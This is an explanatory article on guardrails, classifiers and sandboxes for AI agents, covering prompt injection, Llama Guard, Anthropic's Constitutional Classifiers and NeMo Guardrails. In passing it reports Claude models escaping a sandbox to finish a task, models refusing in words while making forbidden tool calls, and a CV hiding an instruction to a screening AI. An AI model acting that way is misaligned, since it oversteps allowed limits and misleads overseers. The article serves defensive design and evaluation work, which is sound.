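# Guardrails and Sandboxes for AI Agents: How They Work and Where They Fail

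## What an agent does, what can go wrong, and where a check can sit

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and continuing until the task is finished. The actions can be web searches, database queries, shell commands, emails or payments, so an agent can change things that a chatbot could only write about. Companies that deploy agents therefore put controls around the model. A guardrail is a check outside the main model that can block, change or flag the model's inputs, outputs or attempted actions. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, processes, credentials and network addresses a program can reach. Both terms cover many products, which differ mainly in where they apply in the agent's loop and how much information is available at that point.

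### One request through the loop

A shop's support agent is a convenient example because a complete record of one exists. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop with 1,000 orders. It gives a language model tools for reading and changing the shop's database, and a second language model plays the customers. In one run, a customer called Yusuf Rossi writes that order W2378156 has arrived and asks about a couple of exchanges.

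The program around the model, called the harness, first combines that message with the shop's policy, a list of the available tools and the conversation so far to make a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same procedure for OpenAI's coding agent. The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something. If it is a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces a message and control returns to the user.

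In Rossi's case, the model asks for identification, gets a name and a postcode, and calls a tool that turns them into a user ID. It then calls `get_order_details` with the order number. The tool returns the whole record: the delivery address, five items with their prices, the payment method, and the status "delivered". The model looks up the keyboards in stock, proposes one and, once Rossi agrees, calls the exchange tool, which changes the order's status to "exchange requested". Rossi then brings up the second item, a thermostat. The exchange tool accepts only orders with the status "delivered", so it returns an error, and the agent passes the case to a human.

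The shop's policy was already in the agent's prompt. It allows one exchange call per order and stresses that the agent must collect all the items first. The agent ignored this rule, and the customer got only half of what they wanted. A line of code inside the tool blocked a second change to the order. The model in that run, GPT-4o, is long out of date, but the basic loop is the same.

Bolin points out that each new prompt in the loop contains the previous one as an exact prefix. This is important for security because whatever a tool returned at the third step is still in the prompt at the thirtieth, unless the harness has shortened the conversation by then.

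### Where a control can act

There are five places on this path where a control can intervene.

| Point | What a check has to go on in Rossi's case | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | The customer's message and the rest of the prompt | Refuse, rewrite, or answer without calling the model |
| After the model | The proposed reply or tool call | Replace it, or cut parts out |
| Before a tool runs | The tool's name and arguments: this order, these items, this card | Allow, refuse, alter the arguments, ask a human |
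| On the tool's result | The order record, including the home address | Remove data or suspicious text before the model receives it |
| In the operating system beneath | The files, processes and connections of running code | Deny access |

Commercial products give developers direct access to most of these points. Google Cloud's *Callbacks*, the documentation for a product for building customer-service agents, describes hooks where developers can run their own code at each of the first four. If a hook that runs before a tool returns its own result, the harness skips the tool and gives the model that result instead.

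Controls in the operating system, by contrast, do not depend on the conversation. The demonstration refund agent in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) writes a short Python script to calculate restocking deductions. The script runs in a sandbox with a five-second time limit and no network connection through which to send data out, whatever the model wrote. A sandbox may not cover every tool. According to Bolin, the one in OpenAI's Codex covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. Rossi's agent would gain little from a sandbox because all its tools act on a database, where the comparable limit is the database account's permissions.

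The position of a check limits the information available to it. A check on the incoming message runs before the tool call is known. A check in front of the tool has access to the exact arguments but often not the reason for them. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that reads a document and then sends an email. The user may have asked for a summary by email, or an attacker may be stealing the document, and it is hard to tell the two apart with a simple fixed rule. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that harm can come from a series of actions even when the agent had authority to take each one. According to Chu, filtering input and output is enough for a model that takes one input and gives one output, but not for an agent.

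### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks by whether they come from the user, the model or an outsider. A user can misuse the agent deliberately, like the customer in Saboo and Dong's demonstration who demands a $10,000 refund on a $149 order. A user can also be careless and have the agent run a destructive command without understanding what it does. The model can do something harmful that nobody asked for. Anthropic reports, for example, that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task. An outsider can attack through the files, web pages and tools that the agent uses. The Record describes a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV telling the screening system to approve it.

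A more capable model can reduce some of these risks while increasing others. Anthropic observes that weaker models misread situations and make obvious errors, while stronger ones make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ones nobody thought to forbid. The categories also overlap. For example, an attacker can email an employee a prompt to paste into the agent, which then receives the attack as the user's own request.

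The applicant's trick is an instance of prompt injection, in which text that reaches the model as data or as a request makes it follow an attacker's instructions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies these attacks by the attacker's access. In direct injection the attacker can write into the agent's input, while in indirect injection the attacker can only plant text in a place such as a web page or document and wait for the agent to retrieve it.

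People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, and Willison (2024), who named prompt injection, set out to correct this. By his definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a jailbreak tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself. Prompt injection attacks an application, and it requires the application to combine trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from someone else. The victims usually differ too. A jailbreak tends to get a user something the model's developer meant to withhold, whereas an injection can turn the agent against its own user or the company running it. A filter for requests about weapons is unlikely to flag a line asking for Rossi's order to go to a new address.

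Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone will ever fully cure prompt injection. The attack resembles SQL injection, an older attack that tricks a database into running a visitor's text as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model does not separate them. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the NCSC as saying "there is only ever 'next token'". The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls these models "inherently confusable" and advises security teams to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that careful design can reduce but no product can remove.

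### Harmful content and harmful action

Much of the work on safe language models concerns harmful content, meaning text that does damage when someone reads or uses it, such as abuse or instructions for a weapon. Agents can also take harmful actions. A request to look up an order and forward the address contains no objectionable words, but it may be harmful, depending on who is asking and whose order it is. Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents*, a guide for developers, lists harmful content and unsafe actions as separate risks and warns that unsafe actions need checks other than content filters. Some agents also produce no prose to filter when they act. The customer-service agent in *τ²-Bench* (2025), for example, is instructed to send a message or make a tool call in each turn, never both.

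Two experiments suggest that a model trained to refuse harmful requests in conversation may still act on them. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gave six models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated tools in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, along with requests for data that the models had no business retrieving. All six sometimes refused in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. Even when the system prompt told the models to verify authorisation before any call, 219 such cases remained, in a condition with about 4,500 jailbreak runs. To identify refusals, the study took the model's last message, after all the tool calls, and counted it as a refusal only if it contained none of the planted personal data. A filter on that message would therefore have found only a polite refusal, after the model had already made the forbidden call.

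Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models matched requests with and without tools. Among the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call once it had tools. Command R's low rate overstates its safety, because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The comparison is also imperfect, because the versions with tools name particular tools and so differ in wording from the chat versions. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, so I would not apply the percentages to the strongest current systems, but Cartagena and Teixeira's result makes it hard to dismiss the gap as a quirk of small models.

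### Estimates and fixed limits

A classifier gives each input a score and compares it with a threshold someone has set, so it will misjudge some inputs. A permission instead enforces a fixed limit. If the agent's database account is read-only, attempts to write will fail, as Google puts it, "no matter what the model decides". In the simulated businesses of Yao and colleagues, the software enforces some rules and leaves others to the agent. The shop's software rejects any payment method missing from the customer's profile, but the airline's baggage allowances appear only in the written policy, and the agent has to apply them correctly itself. Saboo and Dong call system prompts "soft constraints" for this reason. Writing the refund limit into the prompt makes an excessive refund less likely but does not rule it out.

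Fixed limits also have a weakness, because they enforce exactly what somebody wrote. Díaz and colleagues describe a policy gate, which is software outside the model that allows or refuses a proposed action by fixed rules. Theirs blocks any purchase above $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. Developers can test such a rule and predict what it will do, but it will block a legitimate $501 purchase and allow a fraudulent $99 one. A guard model, a separate model trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy, can take more of the context into account but offers no guarantee. Díaz, Kern and Olive conclude that neither kind of control is enough alone.

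### How to measure a control

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve their goal. It is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries the attacker gets. On a benchmark of prompt injections, Anthropic reports a rate of roughly 0.1% against Claude Opus 4.7 for single attempts, and 5–6% when the attacker gets 100 attempts and can adapt. A rise of this order is expected from repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 9.5% for p = 0.1% and k = 100.

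Three other measures describe the control by itself:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the control catches.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly blocks.
- Precision is the share of blocked items that really were harmful.

Recall and attack success rate are easy to confuse. An attack that a classifier misses can still fail because the model does not act on it or because permissions block the action.

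Precision depends heavily on how rare harmful actions are. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks commands. Anthropic puts the classifier's recall at about 83% for overeager actions and its false alarm rate at about 0.4%. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful, a figure chosen only for illustration. The classifier would catch about 8 of them and block about 40 harmless ones, for a precision of about 17%. If 100 in 10,000 were harmful, its precision would be about 68%. A buyer can therefore learn very little about precision on ordinary traffic from a vendor's figure for a test set that is half attacks.

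### Five approaches and what divides them

Builders of agents disagree about which of these controls to trust most. Some screen the text with a trained classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard. Others write rules that determine what may happen next in the conversation, using a toolkit such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. A third group is less concerned with wording and checks each tool call before it runs. A fourth expects the model and its filters to fail at some point, and runs the agent in a sandbox to limit the damage. Many companies layer several of these controls.

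The disagreement is about how reliable filters are against someone trying to get past them, whether each layer catches what the others miss or they all tend to miss the same things, and whether a sandbox can contain an agent that is good at finding ways out.

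## The case for a trained safety classifier: Llama Guard and its successors

The simplest way to screen text is to search it for forbidden words, but this can block harmless text. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes a case from 1996, when people in the English town of Scunthorpe could not sign up for AOL because a profanity filter matched four letters in the town's name. A trained classifier scores the message as a whole. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 2 includes an exchange in which a user asks how to kill a process in Linux and an assistant explains the command. The classifier labels the exchange safe, while a word filter that included "kill" would have blocked it.

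Meta published the first Llama Guard in December 2023 and has released three more generations. They are useful examples of how a guard model works because Meta publishes the weights, the prompt and its own test results.

### How Llama Guard labels a message

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained further to judge the latest message in a conversation. The policy it applies is part of its prompt. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, set out this design, and the template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still follows it. For each check, the harness builds a prompt in this order:

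1. The task: look for unsafe content in the messages of either the "User" or the "Agent".
2. The policy: a list of hazard categories, each with a code such as S1 and, if the developer wants, a description of what falls under it.
3. The conversation. When the check is on the user's message, the harness must leave out the agent's answer. When it is on the answer, the harness includes both, because the question provides context.
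4. The output format: "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second.

Given a question about making a bomb, Llama Guard 4 generates "unsafe" and then "S9", the code for indiscriminate weapons. Switching the model from checking the user's messages to checking the agent's only requires changing the wording of the prompt, but Inan and colleagues treat the two checks as separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and agents mostly supply it.

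A developer can check the input, the output, or both. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model card for the current version, explains the trade-off. Checking the input stops a bad request before the main model processes it. Checking the output gives the main model a chance to respond harmlessly, so fewer conversations are blocked. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised refusals more.

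### From a probability to a decision

Before a language model generates a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token it could generate. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token for Llama Guard, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token can serve as a score. The harness blocks the message if the score reaches the developer's threshold.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that for the exchange about the Linux process, the model's raw score for "unsafe" is 0.85 below its raw score for "safe", and every other token has negligible probability. The probability of "unsafe" is then 1/(1 + e^0.85), or about 0.30. At a threshold of 0.5, which Meta used when it evaluated Llama Guard 2, the exchange passes. At 0.2 the harness blocks it, which is a false alarm. A developer might still prefer 0.2, because it would also block a harmful reply in vague language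 that scores 0.40 and would pass at 0.5.

A threshold of 0.35 would get both of these right. But over thousands of messages, the scores of harmless and harmful ones overlap, so moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the threshold is low enough to block a message that scores 0.30, the model's generated verdict on that message is still "safe", because that is the most likely first word, and it has no category code. To find out why the harness blocked the message, a developer has to query the model again with one category at a time, which the format allows.

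### The 2023 model

Developers could already send text to moderation services such as Google's Perspective or OpenAI's moderation API. Inan and colleagues objected that these services did not distinguish the user's text from the assistant's, enforced a fixed policy, and gave customers no way to train them further.

Meta built Llama Guard from the smallest version of Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters. Its researchers took opening prompts from an Anthropic dataset, generated answers with one of Meta's models, and had an in-house red team, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, label each prompt and answer. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs in six categories plus "safe". Three quarters went into training and the rest into testing. The categories were very uneven in size, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm. Training took 500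 steps on one machine with eight GPUs.

Inan and colleagues also had to make the model use the policy in the prompt rather than memorise six categories. In some training examples they deleted categories the message did not violate, and in others they deleted every category it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". They shuffled the category numbers too.

*Llama Guard* (2023) compares classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On prompts from Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945, OpenAI's service 0.764 and Perspective 0.728. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's service scored 0.856, slightly above Llama Guard's 0.847. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations that none of the three had trained on, Llama Guard scored 0.626 and OpenAI's service 0.588. Meta's and OpenAI's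 classifiers each led on the test set labelled under their own company's policy, so the large gap on Meta's test is weak evidence of which classifier is better in general.

The evidence on adaptability is more useful. With its original policy in the prompt, Llama Guard scored 0.837 on OpenAI's test set. Replacing that policy with OpenAI's categories raised the score to 0.847, and adding descriptions and two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872, above OpenAI's own service. Neither change required further training. Further training also helped, and with a fifth of the ToxicChat training data, Llama Guard did about as well as plain Llama 2 trained on all of it.

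### What later versions changed

| Version | Built from | Hazard categories | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 6, written by Meta | Policy in the prompt |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3, 8 billion | 11, from MLCommons | Shared hazard list |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 14 | Eight languages, tool calls |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 Scout, cut down to 12 billion | 14 | Text with several images |

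Llama Guard 2 replaced Meta's own categories with a list from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The full list has 13 hazards: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, and elections. A shared list makes it easier to compare classifiers. Meta left out defamation and elections at first because a classifier cannot identify a false claim without current facts. Llama Guard 3 added both, and its documentation notes the same limitation. The addition changed the numbering, so S9 means hate in Llama Guard 2 and indiscriminate weapons in Llama Guard 3. If a developer upgrades without updating the code that handles verdicts, that code will assign them to the wrong categories.

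Llama Guard 2's performance varied widely by hazard, which its average score does not show. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 4% of the violent-crime responses in Meta's test but 28% of the self-harm responses. Part of the reason may be that Meta built on the original Llama Guard training set, which had too few self-harm examples.

Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* describes the version most relevant to agents. That version added a fourteenth category, code interpreter abuse, which covers attempts, in requests or code, to crash the machine running the code or break out of its container. Meta also trained it on the results of search tool calls. Compared with Llama Guard 2, the false alarm rate fell from 67% to 12.5% on code interpreter tests and from 28% to 17% on search. Those rates are still several times the 4% that Meta measured on ordinary English responses. The other 13 categories concern content,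 so none covers an agent that refunds the wrong customer, although a developer could write a category that does.

Llama Guard 3 also came in a 1-billion-parameter version for phones and other small devices and an 11-billion-parameter version for images. Llama Guard 4 replaced the two larger Llama Guard 3 models with a single one that accepts several images at once. On Meta's English test, it had a recall of 69% and a false alarm rate of 11%. For seven other languages, its recall was 43%, two points lower than Llama Guard 3's.

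Llama Guard 3 did worse on the same English test, so these figures don't show a decline from the previous version. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 53%. The same model had scored 94% on the earlier English test. The two tests used different data, and the later one weighted every category equally, so rare hazards counted as much as common ones. A buyer who expected the 94% to hold on other tests would have been badly misled.

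Meta appears not to have released a successor to Llama Guard 4, which its documentation still calls its latest safeguard model. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, apparently without a new Llama Guard. It was Meta's first open-weight model since Llama 4, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, strongly recommends deploying the model with "additional guardrails".

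For prompt injection, Meta offers Prompt Guard, a pair of classifiers that detect injections and jailbreaks. They have 86 million and 22 million parameters, which makes them much smaller than Llama Guard. SecurityWeek reported their release alongside Llama Guard 4 and LlamaFirewall, a tool for running several such checks together.

### Policies supplied at run time

Llama Guard accepts a new policy, but Meta trained it mainly on Meta's own categories. Several newer guard models leave the policy entirely to the developer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, that write out their reasoning about the developer's policy before giving a verdict. In the implementation Mozilla.ai documents in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy becomes the system message and the reply ends with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". Developers can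 inspect the reasoning. They can also set the model's reasoning effort, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025).

This is attractive when a policy is new or changes often, because nobody has to collect labelled examples first. Whether it gives better verdicts is less clear. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model reached 46.3% accuracy on OpenAI's internal test with several policies, against 43.2% for GPT-5. OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. Reasoning also adds delay and expense. According to Maginative, OpenAI has spent up to 16% of total compute on safety reasoning in some recent launches.

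Two models from 2026 still accept a freely written policy but answer without reasoning first. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* describes a 3-billion-parameter model that takes a policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence. It computes a score from only the probabilities of "yes" and "no". To stop the model from memorising a fixed set of policies, Mistral AI wrote pairs of easily confused policies and had a language model rewrite safe texts so that each version broke one policy but not the other. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the model matched or beat much larger classifiers with fixed categories.

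Ponak and colleagues introduce PolicyLM, which scores several categories of a custom policy in one pass. It is smaller still, at 1.7 billion parameters. They recommend it for live chat, where a guard model that generates its answer word by word can take seconds per check. Developers can therefore use a custom policy without a slow classifier. The reasoning models still offer an explanation that a human moderator can check.

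### Classifying text as it streams

Chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still generating it. A classifier that needs the finished reply must either delay the display or classify the text after the user has seen it. Qwen, Alibaba's language-model team, released Qwen3Guard partly to solve this problem. The streaming version has one output layer for the user's prompt and another for the reply (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Qwen, 2025). The second layer labels each token safe, unsafe or potentially controversial as it arrives, so the surrounding software can cut off the reply immediately.

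A reply can start harmlessly and become harmful later. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents StreamGuard, which forecasts harm in the text still to come. Its training uses sample continuations scored by Qwen3Guard.

*PGuard* (2026) classifies content using the main model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which that model also computes its next token. This is faster than running a separate model on every message. PGuard has separate thresholds for prompts and replies and for text and images, and it can send flagged content to a slower reasoning model for a second check. Its classifier is less portable than a separate model, however, because it depends on one main model's internals.

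For agents, streaming matters mainly for the text a user sees. A tool call has no effect until the harness runs it, so a classifier can check the complete call first.

### Why builders rely on a separate classifier

One argument for a separate classifier is that developers can update it and the main model independently. A guard model such as Llama Guard takes ordinary text as input, so it works with any main model, including one that the developer can use only through another company's service. Meta, for instance, offers Llama Guard 4 as a direct replacement for Llama Guard 3 in systems built on Llama 3.

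A guard model is also quicker and safer to update than the main model. Retraining a large model to refuse a new kind of request takes time and can change its other behaviour. With a guard model, developers can add a category to the prompt, and it takes effect on the next message. Even a full training run is small, and the original Llama Guard's took 500 steps. Developers can also test the guard separately, measure its errors and adjust its threshold without changing the product's other behaviour.

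A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that a classifier stops determined attackers. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best published answer.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that blocks jailbreaks with classifiers trained on synthetic text. Anthropic generated large amounts of this text from a written "constitution" that defines harmful and acceptable content, so changing the constitution can produce new training data for a new threat. One classifier checked the user's input and another checked the output as it streamed. The system increased compute by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its practical use.

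Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the system at Anthropic after further testing turned up attacks in which neither the input nor the output looked harmful by itself. They replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that scores the output together with the input. This was more robust but used 50% more compute. They then added a first-stage classifier that needs less compute and passes only about 10% of traffic to the exchange classifier. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computing time but does not cause a refusal, so that stage can be very sensitive.

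The last change was to replace that first stage with a linear probe. At each token, the probe computes a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations and converts it into a probability of harm. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

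The probe was hard to train because it had to score every token, while the labels applied to whole exchanges. If two replies share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score towards 0.5 throughout the opening, since half of its labels are "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the error at each position in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the raw score averaged over 16 tokens and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Positions with low scores then have almost no weight, so the opening can keep its low score. A high score in a harmless exchange has a large weight and is penalised heavily. The averaging prevents one stray token from triggering a block.

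In the final system, the probe runs on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system judges those exchanges by a weighted average of the two raw scores, with 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. This worked better than combining two classifiers, apparently because two classifiers make more similar errors.

To test each design, Anthropic paid red-teamers to look for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

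| Design | Computing cost (previous design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the best-supported result. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction from the exchange classifier, which works out to about 29-fold from the previous design. If the previous design still added 23% to the compute needed to run the main model, the new one would add less than 1%.

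The refusal rate is also very low, at 0.05% of requests over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. This figure includes correct refusals, so the share of harmless requests the system would have blocked is even lower. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% rate with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the changes they describe.

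The evidence on robustness is encouraging but more limited than it appears in the table. The rate for the final system is based on one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, and the rate for the old design on 13 in 695,000. If the two were equally robust, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the new system about 15% of the time. The prizes and questions also changed between rounds. Still, 1,736 hours of paid effort produced no method that worked on all eight questions. The two-stage version without a probe had passed the same test, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme later broke it with automated tools and substantial effort.

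Anthropic's result also covers a narrower task than Llama Guard's. The constitution in these tests dealt with weapons capable of mass casualties, which hardly ever come up in ordinary use, so a sensitive classifier can block the subject without disturbing many people. Harmful refunds and emails are not so clearly separate from an agent's ordinary ones. The probe, which is the part of the system that takes the least compute, is also less independent of the main model, and that independence is part of the appeal of classifiers. It needs access to the main model's activations, which a company that rents its model from someone else does not usually have.

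## The case for rules written by the developer: NeMo Guardrails

A request for weapons instructions looks much the same in every product, so one classifier can serve many companies, but whether an agent should refund a keyboard depends on the shop. The shop's developer knows the return period, which subjects the agent should avoid and when a human should take over, and can write these as rules. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit for writing such rules and enforcing them while the agent runs.

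*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes a toolkit that works as a proxy between the user and the language model. The application passes each message to the toolkit, which runs the developer's checks, queries the model if needed, and returns a reply. The rules are text files. As with the policy in Llama Guard's prompt, a developer can edit them without retraining the main model.

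### Five kinds of rail

NVIDIA calls each programmed check or conversation rule a rail. Its *Guardrails Process* and *Guardrails Configuration* sort rails into five kinds by when they run.

| Kind of rail | When it runs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Input | When the user's message arrives | Reject the message, or alter it, for example by masking a card number |
| Dialog | Once the toolkit has a label for what the user wants | Run an action, send a fixed reply, or have the model produce the next step |
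| Retrieval | After a search of the company's documents | Drop a passage, or mask part of it, before the model receives it |
| Execution | Before and after a custom action, which is a Python function supplied by the developer | Check what goes into the action and what comes out |
| Output | When a reply is ready | Reject the reply, or remove sensitive data from it |

Dialog rails are distinctive because they determine what happens next in the conversation. The other kinds inspect a piece of text or data, much as a guard model does. No rail works at the level of the operating system, so if an action runs a script, the toolkit can check the script beforehand but cannot limit which files it opens.

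### A refund rule in Colang

Developers write dialog rails in Colang, a small language that NVIDIA designed as a mixture of English and Python. A shop might write this:

```
define user ask for refund
  "I want my money back"
  "Can you refund my keyboard?"

define bot refuse refund
  "The 30-day return period for this order has ended."

define flow refund
  user ask for refund
  $returnable = execute check_return_period
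  if $returnable
    bot offer refund
  else
    bot refuse refund
```

The first block defines the canonical form "ask for refund", a short paraphrase of what a message means. The two sentences under it are examples of how a customer might phrase the request. The second block gives the exact words the agent sends when the next step is "refuse refund".

The third block is the rule itself, called a flow. Its first line names it, and the next makes it start whenever a customer's message has the form "ask for refund". The line with `execute` runs a Python function, which here looks up the delivery date and returns true if fewer than 30 days have passed since then. The toolkit stores the result in `$returnable`. If it is true, the next step is "offer refund", and otherwise it is "refuse refund". The file contains no wording for "offer refund", so the model has to write that reply.

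### One message through the flow

Suppose a customer writes, "This keyboard is far too loud, can I send it back and get a refund?" The message matches neither of the two example sentences, so the toolkit has to work out whether it means the same thing. It searches an index for the examples closest in meaning and puts them into a prompt with their canonical forms and the conversation so far. Rebedea and colleagues show a prompt with five such examples. The model completes the prompt with a form for the new message, ideally "ask for refund". The developer's list guides the model, but the model could also write a form that isn't on it, such as "complain about product".

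If the form matches a flow, the toolkit takes the next step from that flow, which here means running the Python function. If no flow matches, it adds the most similar flows to a prompt and has the model generate a next step. Rebedea and colleagues give the example of a travel agent with a flow for booking bus tickets, where the model should produce a similar sequence when a customer wants a flight.

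The last stage is the reply. If the customer's 30 days have ended, the customer gets the shop's sentence word for word. Otherwise, the model writes the reply, with "offer refund" as its instruction.

A message can therefore require three model calls in sequence. In 2023, this made a reply take about three times as long and cost about three times as much as a plain call. According to NVIDIA, the toolkit now has two shortcuts. One uses the canonical form of the closest example without calling the model. The other has the model predict the form, the next step and the reply in a single call, though the reply sometimes needs a second call.

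### Colang 2

The refund rule is in Colang 1.0, where every flow is active by default. According to NVIDIA's *What's Changed*, a flow in Colang 2.0 runs only if the developer activates it, starting from an entry point called `main`. The developer must also explicitly turn on the use of the language model for unmatched messages. Variables are local to a flow unless the developer makes them global, several actions can run at the same time, files can import other files, and the keywords `define` and `execute` are gone. Colang 2.0 files make it easier to see which rules are in force, but a rule does nothing if the developer forgets to activate it.

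Colang 2.0 has been slow to replace the earlier version. It was expected to become the toolkit's default in version 0.11.0, according to the release notes for version 0.9.0, reposted in NewReleases' *github NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.9.0*. The toolkit has since reached 0.24.1, and NVIDIA's *Colang 2.0 Guide* still describes Colang 2.0 as a beta.

### What is fixed and what is estimated

The developer's files set the order in which steps run. If they put a check before the main model, the toolkit runs it on every message, whatever the message contains. The reliability of the verdict depends on the check. NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* lists 36 built-in rails. Some apply exact rules, such as searching for a text pattern or testing a condition on a tool call's arguments. Many others send the text to a model. The "self check" rails query a language model with a prompt the developer can edit, and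 another rail calls Llama Guard. With that rail, the toolkit ensures that Llama Guard checks each message, but Llama Guard is as likely to be wrong as it would be without the toolkit.

The refund rule mixes the two. The date comparison is exact, but it runs only if the model has labelled the message "ask for refund". If the model labels it "complain about product", the flow never starts, and the model may improvise an offer. A limit that must always hold therefore belongs in the function that issues the refund, just as a line of code inside the exchange tool stopped the second change to Yusuf Rossi's order.

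The program also has to interpret the model's answer correctly. The 2023 code for checking replies prompted the model to judge whether a reply was legal, ethical and harmless, and blocked the reply only if the answer contained "no", so an empty or garbled answer counted as approval. Until recently, the content-safety rails had a similar weakness, where the toolkit could treat an answer it failed to read as a passed check. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 report that such failures now appear as errors.

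### The 2023 tests

Rebedea and colleagues evaluated the toolkit with models that are now obsolete, so their figures are mostly of historical interest. They tested topical rails, which are dialog flows for steering a conversation, by converting two sets of labelled messages into Colang. One set covered 77 banking intents and had 231 test messages, and the other covered 76 kinds of small talk and had 226. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produced the right canonical form for 77% of the banking messages and the right next step for 83%. For small talk, the figures were 89% and 90%.

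GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer model, got only 38% of the banking forms right. It tended to word them differently, and the program required an exact match. When the program also accepted forms with a similar meaning, the figure rose to 73%. Whether a flow starts can depend on how strictly the program compares two short phrases, which is easy to overlook when reading the flow.

The moderation test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from Anthropic's datasets. On its own, text-davinci-003 blocked 24% of the harmful prompts. A yes-or-no check on the input raised this to 87%, and a second check on the reply raised it to 97%, but the two checks also blocked 5% of the harmless prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo blocked 93% of the harmful prompts on its own and about 99% with both checks, which also blocked 2% of the harmless ones. The rails made a large difference to text-davinci-003, which refused little on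 its own, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain of about six prompts is too small to support much of a conclusion.

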